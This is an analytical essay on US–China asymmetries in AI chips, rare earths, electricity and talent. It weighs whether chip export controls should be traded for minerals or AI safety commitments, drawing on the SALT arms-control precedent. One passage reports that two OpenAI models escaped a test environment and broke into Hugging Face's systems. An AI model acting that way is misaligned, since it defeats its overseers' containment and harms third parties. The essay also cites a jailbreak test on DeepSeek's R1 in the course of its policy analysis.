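# US–China Asymmetries in Chips, Energy, Manufacturing and Talent as a Basis for AI Bargains

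## What it would mean to offset unequal advantages in AI

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), but they lead in different things. American companies design the most advanced AI chips and train the most capable models. China has a larger electricity supply and manufacturing base, and it refines most of the world's rare earths. Chinese companies also publish strong AI models that anyone can download. Since 2022 Washington has tightly restricted which of these American technologies China can buy, and Beijing has responded with its own restrictions. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments began to relax some of these restrictions in exchange for concessions from each other.

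Washington might extend such trading by offering access to American chips in exchange for Chinese magnets, for transformers and other power equipment, or for a promise to hold back the release of the most capable Chinese models. It is much less clear whether such a bargain would be stable or whether one side would soon have reason to break it. In arms control, an asymmetry is an advantage that one country has and the other lacks, or has to a much smaller degree. An offset occurs when a country accepts a rival's advantage in one asset because its own advantage in another makes up for it.

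### Chips, models and rare earths

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia is the dominant designer. Compute is the total processing capacity available to train and run AI models, which depends on the number and quality of chips.

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training means running huge quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Training the largest models on a single chip would take many centuries, so developers split the work among tens of thousands of chips, which run for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. The speed of the memory and of the links between chips therefore matters as well as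 how fast each chip does arithmetic. Training also requires a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A country with worse chips can make up part of the difference by running more of them, if it has enough electricity.

Running a trained model, called inference, also requires chips, but it favours different hardware from training. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, as ill-suited to training large models but ideal for inference because of its memory. A licence to sell the H20 to China does more to help the country use AI widely than to help Chinese companies build the most capable models.

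A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Its developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them to make the model open-weight. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A promise to limit publishing could therefore cover only future models.

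Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Negotiators often discuss rare earths together with other minerals whose supply China dominates, such as gallium and germanium, which go into products from chips to military equipment.

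### How each country controls exports

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The current American controls on chips date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips above a certain performance level and of the machines that make them. Before that, Washington followed what Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale", under which the permitted level could rise as long as China stayed a few generations behind. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the break with that approach as a fundamental change of strategy. Rhodium Group calls the new policy "freeze-in-place" because the permitted level no longer rose with Chinese progress.

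The first thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that avoided them by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS closed the gap with two other measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20.

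A chip above the threshold needs a export licence, and approval depends heavily on how officials review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", refusal is almost certain, as the law firm Fenwick explains, while case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 meets these limits, but its newer, faster designs do not.

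Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly than controls on chips, which limit what China can buy this year. Without lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, China is limited in what it can make for itself for years. Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their rules on such tools with its own, and since December 2024 US controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. US controls also apply to foreign companies that use American technology to make controlled goods. Rhodium Group calls the controls on tools "foundational", because they aim to hold back China's chip industry, and contrasts them with "transactional" controls that Washington imposes or lifts to bargain. The distinction is not always clear, even to the officials in charge. In 2025 two members of President Trump's cabinet gave conflicting accounts of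 whether easing controls on the H20 chip was a concession in return for magnets.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. About 570 chips at the January ceiling would provide that much.

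China now has its own licensing system. Since April 2025 exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 Beijing announced wider controls that added five elements and, much like the American rules, covered products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese material. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year, and it has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. Beijing has also extended its suspension of a December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, imposed in retaliation for chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia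 saga* (2026). Licences suit bargaining because officials can grant a few at a time, but for the same reason neither side can count on them to last.

### The precedent of unequal missile ceilings

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to unequal limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. For missiles on submarines, the protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States 710 launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union 950 on 62. The two countries started from 656 and 740 submarine launchers and could add more only by retiring one older launcher for each new one. Counting silos and submarine launchers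 together, the United States began with 1,710 and the Soviet Union with 2,358.

The Nixon administration accepted this gap because the agreement left out areas in which America led. It put no limit on warheads, and American missiles increasingly carried several, each able to strike a separate target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). American missiles were also more accurate, and the United States had more heavy bombers, which the agreement did not count. The Pentagon's history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, explains the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for this technological lead. But the two governments signed the same ceilings without agreeing on which advantages they offset. The Soviet delegation declared that the submarine ceilings only partly made up for America's overseas submarine bases and its allies' submarines, and the American delegation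 rejected the argument.

The offset could also shrink over the agreement's five years, because the Soviet Union was free to put MIRVs on its own missiles, which were larger and could carry more weight. Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union, and the administration supported it, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. Jackson's view mattered because a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. At a breakfast in August 1974, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, asked whether Moscow could have an edge in total launchers in return for an American edge in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, rejected the idea outright. That November, at Vladivostok, the two sides agreed that each could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.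 The Belfer Center's *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* credits these equal ceilings with resolving the earlier quarrels over compensation, but adds that they placed no substantial control on existing or planned weapons.

Schlesinger's own standard was "essential equivalence", by which he meant rough equality in throw weight, the load that a missile force can lift. The phrase came to stand for a broader doctrine that two nuclear forces may differ in their parts if they are roughly equal overall. In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Jones gave the conditions for equivalence to Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. American advantages in some characteristics should offset Soviet advantages in others, and American forces should neither be inferior nor look inferior. The Joint Chiefs warned against relying on statistics of destructive power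 alone and wanted the comparison to include perceptions, differences in industrial base, and how fast the Soviet Union could expand its forces in a crisis.

Even this looser standard compared one nuclear force with another, when the two were roughly equal. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* stresses that serious negotiation began only once the Soviet Union was close to parity. It also stresses that a new military capability took about a decade to field at the time. New AI capabilities, by comparison, appear every few months.

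### Barter, balance and limit

People who talk about an AI deal between Washington and Beijing can mean three different things. The simplest is a barter, in which each side gives up something it values less than what it receives, without having to show that the two are equal. In July 2025, for example, Washington lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. Negotiators call this joining of separate disputes issue linkage. A barter requires each side to want what the other offers. In January 2026, CSIS's *Export Controls* recounts, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200 chips could not enter the country, although Washington had licensed them.

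A trade that benefits both countries can still upset the balance between them, which depends on where they stand relative to each other afterward. Suppose Washington licenses a large shipment of chips in return for a year's supply of magnets. Both countries gain, because American carmakers keep their factories open and Chinese developers train better models. But the carmakers use up the magnets within the year, while the chips supply compute for several years. An American official who cares mainly about the lead in AI would call that a loss. The SALT negotiators had trouble comparing one side's missiles with the other's, and judging whether this trade is balanced would be harder because it requires comparing chips with magnets.

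A capability limit is a promise by both countries to restrict what they build. For instance, they might cap the compute used to train any single model because they fear accidents or losing control of very capable systems. Export controls are a form of access denial, which withholds something a rival needs to build AI. Relaxing them does not by itself limit either country's AI development, and more chips in China would probably lead to more development there. A capability limit also doesn't necessarily make the two countries more equal. An equal cap would constrain the leading country first, while a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead.

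SALT I took the form of an arms limit, and the American side defended the agreement's unequal numbers as a balance. A chips-for-safety deal would be a barter. Washington would ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, which might include accepting a limit.

| Asset | Who leads | What the leader could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | United States, with most production in Taiwan | Licences to buy or rent chips |
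| Chipmaking tools | United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Licences for machines, parts and servicing |
| Frontier models | United States | Access to models, or restraint in training them |
| Open-weight models | China | Restraint in publishing weights |
| Electricity supply | China | Little directly, since the power stays in China |
| Hardware manufacturing | China | Transformers, batteries and other equipment |
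| Rare earths and other critical minerals | China | Export licences |
| Talent | Neither clearly | Visas and research exchanges |

Supporters of trading access to chips argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give Washington something to exchange for minerals or safety commitments. Opponents would keep chip controls out of any deal because they regard compute as the advantage China can least easily replace. Advocates of mutual limits worry more about what either country might build than about who is ahead. Beijing objects to the controls themselves and is pursuing self-reliance in chips whether or not Washington agrees to sell.

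## The case for trading access to American chips

The argument for trading away the chip controls rests on three claims. The controls deprive China of compute it badly wants, so Beijing would make concessions to have them relaxed. They have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, so Washington would lose less by relaxing them than it once feared. China is also developing its own chips, so access to American ones will matter less to Beijing each year. The argument concludes that Washington should exchange the controls for something lasting while Beijing still wants American chips.

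Supporters of trading access to American chips want different things in return. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wants an agreement on AI safety. The Trump administration has sought minerals and better trade terms. Nvidia and some officials would sell China older chips mainly to keep it dependent on American hardware.

### What the controls cost China

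Beijing wants the United States to relax its chip controls. The Japan Times (2025) counts this among China's biggest requests of American officials in recent years. When the two governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House and wants to keep them, notes in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that DeepSeek and Alibaba complain of a shortage of compute. He estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce only about 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions.

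Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the export controls. Estimates of the gap in the first half of 2026 ranged from two or three months, in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, to eight months, from Mallaby in June. Asia Society adds that the gap was once 12 to 14 months and shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. It might have shrunk sooner without them, however. The controls also had a large loophole. McGuire conceded in the spring that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule restricts one such route, through data centres abroad. The narrow gap is therefore evidence about controls with loopholes, and tighter ones might have more effect.

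The third step in the argument is that Washington loses some of its bargaining power with every year it waits. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China but describes them as "only postponing the inevitable". MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, calls them "a policy of the past", because Beijing would rather put up with weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently.

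McGuire, by contrast, thinks the shortage of chips will hurt China more as training runs grow. Both views could be correct, because they fit different kinds of licence. A licence to buy one particular chip loses value as Chinese chips approach it in quality, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank quoted in Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026), expected Huawei to match the H200 in late 2027 at the earliest. A licence to buy whatever Nvidia is selling at the time could gain value, since McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip will go from about five times as good as Huawei's to 17 times as good within two years. So the advice to sell early makes more sense for the H200 than for open-ended access. It also depends on Beijing being impatient to buy, and Beijing has less reason to pay a high price now if it expects to have good chips of its own soon.

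### A safety pact

Mallaby supported the controls in a long essay in January 2023. He began to doubt them after Chinese companies produced strong models. His doubts grew during a visit to China in March 2026, because people in companies and research institutes there brought up AI safety unprompted. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 such conversations in eight days. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster.

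Mallaby's proposal depends on separating two dangers: a war between the United States and China fought with AI, and criminals or terrorists getting hold of a very capable model. He thinks deterrence can prevent the war, as it did between the nuclear powers, and suggests that slightly stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. Deterrence does little to stop criminals or terrorists. He most fears an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can outdo humans at some hacking tasks. When attackers used American models in a large cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off their access, which would have been impossible if the attackers had downloaded the models.

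Mallaby proposes that both governments review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and stop companies from publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Other countries would receive AI if they accepted the same rules, as countries without nuclear weapons received civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He believes they would have little choice, because no other country can build advanced AI independently. He would loosen chip controls as a "sweetener" if Beijing insisted on one, but would not give up the controls unilaterally.

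Mallaby's argument holds even if the controls work moderately well, because he cares more about proliferation than about the American lead. He says in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation* that he is happy for the United States to stay ahead but would trade away some of its advantage for a joint agreement. His argument would fail if the controls worked so well that China could not produce a dangerous open-weight model. McGuire leans this way. He says the best open-weight models come from China, so the most direct way to limit them is to hold back Chinese AI. Mallaby replies that even a 15-month lead would only delay the problem.

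Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, regards the US lead as the reason the two countries are talking. He said in May 2026 that they would not be having the same discussions if China were this far ahead, according to Domino Theory. If he is right, giving China access to many more chips could weaken its reason to keep negotiating. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get both countries to slow down. That threat would be weak if US chip controls could not hold China back.

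It is also unclear whether Beijing needs the offer of chips to restrict dangerous AI models. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, raised this doubt with Mallaby in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* in July 2026, shortly after two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Schneider expects Chinese leaders to restrict dangerous models for their own reasons once a Chinese model does something similar. As long as they don't believe in the danger, he sees little sense in giving them chips in exchange for guarding against it.

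Mallaby's best answer is that China might restrict such a model at home and still let its companies release the weights abroad, where they would mostly disrupt Western networks. The United States would then be trading chips for restraint that Beijing would not choose by itself. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), although most of the chip controls were still in place. That suggests Beijing will talk without being offered chips in return, but a ban on publishing weights would be a much larger concession than talks.

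### Minerals and trade terms

In April 2025 President Trump banned sales of the H20 to China and imposed triple-digit tariffs. China responded by cutting exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, and three months later Trump allowed the H20 sales. Fortune (2025) observed that he now seemed to treat chip controls as tools for economic dealmaking. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the 2018 law behind the controls limits them to national security and certain foreign policy aims, and that officials had never before used them as bargaining chips.

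Trading chips for minerals can make sense whether or not the export controls have failed. China has to want the chips, and Washington has to value the minerals more than the compute it gives up. If the controls work well, Beijing will offer more for relief, but Washington will also give up more by granting it.

But minerals are a poor example of "something lasting", because Beijing can stop granting licences again and has now seen that doing so gets results. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the rare-earth controls frightened Washington into a détente that may sacrifice its long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. The trade could still make sense if the United States used the time to develop other suppliers. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to the H200. FDD (2025) reported that when Trump announced in December 2025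 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China, his price was 25% of the revenue. The US government would collect that money from chip companies, so it isn't a concession by Beijing.

### Dependence on American hardware

Advocates of selling older chips to China see the sale itself as the benefit. Nvidia's position, as Mallaby summarises it, is that China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones, so it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's. Rhodium Group attributes the same aim to the Trump administration and sees it as an attempt to return to the sliding scale used before October 2022.

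ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". An opinion piece in The Washington Times adds that buyers who can legally get older chips have more reason to stay in regulated channels, where officials can see them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* also warns against giving up the world's largest chip market, but it assumes that AI progress has levelled off. Progress has since sped up, which makes any compute sold to China more consequential.

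This version requires export controls to work in the future even though they supposedly do not work now. If they worked now, Washington would do better to keep withholding the chips, but dependence gives Washington leverage only if cutting China off later would hurt. Both conditions could hold in principle, because a country that has built its software and data centres around Nvidia's chips might find it harder to switch than one that never bought them. But McGuire notes that a cut-off would take effect only after a lag of a few years.

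MacCarthy explains that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could exploit the vulnerability at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing can limit how far American hardware spreads without refusing every chip, by approving imports selectively or making companies buy Chinese chips as well. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* reports that Chinese companies had not bought a single H200 by mid-May 2026, and Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the licensed chips were still not moving in September.

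The dependence argument also weakens the other two in a negotiation. If American officials say publicly that selling chips to China is good for the United States, Beijing will wonder why it should offer magnets or a safety agreement in return.

### Costly but not decisive

Mallaby says that the controls slow China only "a bit" and that he is not sure what they achieve. In the same interview, he calls them "an act of aggression" that has deeply disrupted some of China's most important companies. These claims seem to conflict. If the controls hardly work, it is hard to see why Beijing would let Washington influence which models Chinese companies publish to get them lifted.

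The best reply is that the controls hurt China but are not decisive. Schneider explains that training a model takes much less compute than running it for many users, which is called inference. ChinaTalk estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as China. A Chinese company can still stay within months of the frontier by concentrating its scarce chips on a few training runs and saving effort through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation helps much less with serving hundreds of millions of people, so the shortage hurts most there. China could therefore gain a great deal from more chips even if they did little to narrow the gap between the best models. If this is right, Washington should offer inference chips like the H20.

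This removes the contradiction but creates a problem for Mallaby. He believes that the country that uses AI across its economy will benefit more than the one that reaches the frontier first, and that such widespread use requires data centres full of chips. By his account, then, chips for running models would help China where it matters most. He can accept that because he fears criminals more than China. An official who shares his view of the race but not his priorities would consider it a bad trade.

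The reply also describes a China that is short of chips, and a large enough sale would end that shortage. The Institute for Progress expected H200 sales to let Chinese companies build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, at roughly 50% higher cost. Lifting the controls could therefore be decisive even if imposing them was not. The argument for trading access is strongest when the number of chips is limited.

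### Controls in several layers

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a comment published by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House on 29 April 2026, starts from similar premises. It criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. Smugglers get round the controls, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers are learning to do more with the same hardware. The benefits of AI also depend increasingly on how widely people use it, often through smaller models that don't need the best chips.

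Mallaby would respond to these weaknesses by trading away some of the controls, while Chatham House would keep them and add other restrictions. It suggests compute thresholds that would affect who can train powerful AI, limits on which queries people can run on a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all of these would be harder than evading one, provided that allies adopted the same rules and left no gaps between countries.

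The comment offers Beijing nothing in return, so it is more an alternative to bargaining than a better bargain. Its restrictions would work fairly well against distillation, because a company has to query an American model a very large number of times to copy it. They would do little about Chinese open-weight models, because users can run those on their own machines, where no one can limit their queries.

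For anyone who wants to trade, though, cloud access has an advantage over chips because a provider can switch it off the day Beijing breaks an agreement, while chips that have reached China keep working. But the provider would first have to know which customers are Chinese, and Mallaby and McGuire both doubt that this would be easy.

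## The case for keeping chip controls out of any deal

Opponents of trading away the chip controls usually begin with what advantages the United States would have left. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire writes that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. He sees a large American lead only in hardware, and he concludes that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI. By this account, the United States would have no other large advantage to rely on if it traded the controls away.

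Selling chips would also make China's other advantages more useful, since cheap electricity does little for AI without enough processors to use it. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, it is possible, perhaps even likely, that the first million-chip AI cluster would have been built in China if the Biden administration had not blocked exports. McGuire estimated that three million H200s, roughly China's old share of Nvidia's business, would at least triple the computing power China could add at home in 2026. Sales never came close to that. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

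### Pressure before agreement

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire explains how he would combine the controls with diplomacy. Like Mallaby, he thinks both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. But he believes Beijing worries much more about falling behind the United States and uses safety talks to seek American technology. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls. He also cites leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

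McGuire puts the American lead at about eight months, which Beijing thinks it can make up. As long as it thinks so, he argues, it will refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up. If the lead were wide and growing fast, and American AI looked like a profound threat to Chinese security, Beijing would find even modest limits on American AI worth a concession. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, because it would expect the United States to detect any cheating with its superior models and retaliate.

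To get there, he would close the loopholes that let China buy American chips, rent them through the cloud, smuggle them, or make its own with American tools. He says that could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026 and the best models need more computing power each year. Washington could hold safety talks in the meantime but would refuse to discuss export controls in them. He calls this combination "maximum pressure" with dialogue and expects an agreement only later.

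McGuire doesn't show how he arrives at 18 to 24 months. The estimate assumes that Washington can close several loopholes at once and that Chinese companies won't find new ones. Those companies could also keep learning from American models through distillation.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the day of the summit, makes a similar forecast. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened controls on chips and tools, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the loopholes have stayed open or Washington has loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies also use American chips to help serve customers at home, which frees their own older chips for data centres they build around the world.

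The paper suggests that the US gives up more in a chip sale than it first appears. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and the experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. As AI models do more of the research themselves, an early advantage in compute should grow faster. A shipment of chips could then affect the US–China gap long after newer chips have replaced it, which makes it hard to judge how many magnets would be a fair exchange.

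Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be good for safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a wider gap would improve them, since a company two years behind might be even more tempted to skip testing.

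Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with Chinese developers and accuses Chinese labs of copying American models. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring evidence against them. The criticism seems fairest where Anthropic says the prospects for safety talks are best when the American lead is large, because Anthropic offers no example of this. Anthropic also leaves out the outcome Mallaby wants, in which China stays close behind and both governments restrict dangerous models.

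### Talks without chips

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also wants to keep chips out of the negotiations, but he doesn't think Washington has to build a bigger lead first. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) rejects any chips-for-safety deal and calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks people in China take extreme AI risks more seriously than they did in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If managing these risks is already in China's interest, Washington has less reason to offer chips in exchange for cooperation.

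Singer would start with how to test models. The two sides could compare ways of organising red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not share their methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data, or biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. American developers would advise their government on what to keep secret.

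McGuire would accept narrow talks too. He expects them to build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, while Singer thinks the two sides can already use them for technical work. Singer's plan also avoids McGuire's main objection, because comparing tests doesn't stop China from catching up. For the same reason, it does little about Mallaby's main fear, since a Chinese company could run excellent tests, find its model dangerous, and still publish the weights.

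Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the 2022 chip controls under Biden, wants to keep the American lead while holding regular, senior-level talks with China. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) points to the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing agreed to it while the chip controls were in force, so tight controls don't prevent every agreement. But the statement put no limit on the models China could build, and it took more than a year to negotiate even though, as Sullivan says, hardly any reasonable person would argue for the opposite. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI.

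### Putting a price on security

Another argument for keeping the controls out of deals is that selling exemptions undermines the reason for having them. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks* (2025), American companies historically could not pay for exemptions from security controls, however much revenue they lost. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for permission to sell the H20. The payment does not reduce any security risk the chip poses. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* accepts that there could be good policy reasons to allow the sales, but argues that the payment casts doubt on the original ban.

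The administration answered that the threat was small. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and noted that China already used it widely, according to Digital Watch's *Trump's potential Nvidia deal with China raises national security risks*. This is a reasonable argument for lifting the ban, but it doesn't explain the payment.

The payments could weaken the controls legally. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the revenue share is open to challenge. China has also complained about the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules let a country restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) examines whether that exception covers the American measures. Each exemption that Washington sells helps China argue that the controls'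 real purpose is commercial. A defeat at the WTO might change little, though. Its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

Losing allied support would matter more. The controls on chipmaking tools depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies give up sales to China. A Dutch minister can defend the lost sales as a contribution to common security, but less easily while Washington collects a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, warned that other countries might see new restrictions as a restart of the trade war, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). So far, the loss of allied support is mostly a prediction. The Dutch government has objected to American plans for tighter tool controls,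 but it did so on behalf of ASML, which makes lithography machines, and not because of Nvidia's payments.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China has learned from such deals that Washington will back down under pressure, which weakens the threat of future controls.

A government can weaken its chip controls without formally trading them away. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024. If Trump is right, his government weakened enforcement to protect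 the truce without getting anything specific in return.

### Bills in Congress

Many in Congress want to write the chip controls into law so that a president can't easily trade them away. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) argues that presidents can waive or bargain away rules that rest only on executive action, and that Beijing therefore treats every summit as a chance to unwind them. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told a House committee in April 2026 that Washington should grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China. He said nobody in 1962 would have considered licensing America's second-best rockets to Moscow.

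Three chip bills are close to passing as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which was stuck until after the November elections. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, and that leaders expected to release the full package within days. None was law as of 4 December.

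| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill; a House committee approved a similar version 42–0 in March |
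| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, or face American controls on their companies | Cleared for the defence bill, with softer rules on servicing |
| Remote access | Extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | The House has passed a separate bill; the AI Overwatch Act includes similar language |

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict a president's bargaining most. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so Washington could no longer offer its best chips in a deal before mid-2028. It could still offer the H200 unless Congress objected within 30 days. Congress objects to arms sales by joint resolution, which a president can veto, so blocking chip sales through a similar procedure would often require a two-thirds majority.

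The MATCH Act would leave the president more room to bargain. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission, which a president could grant or refuse as part of a deal. That permission is valuable to China because lithography machines need constant servicing.

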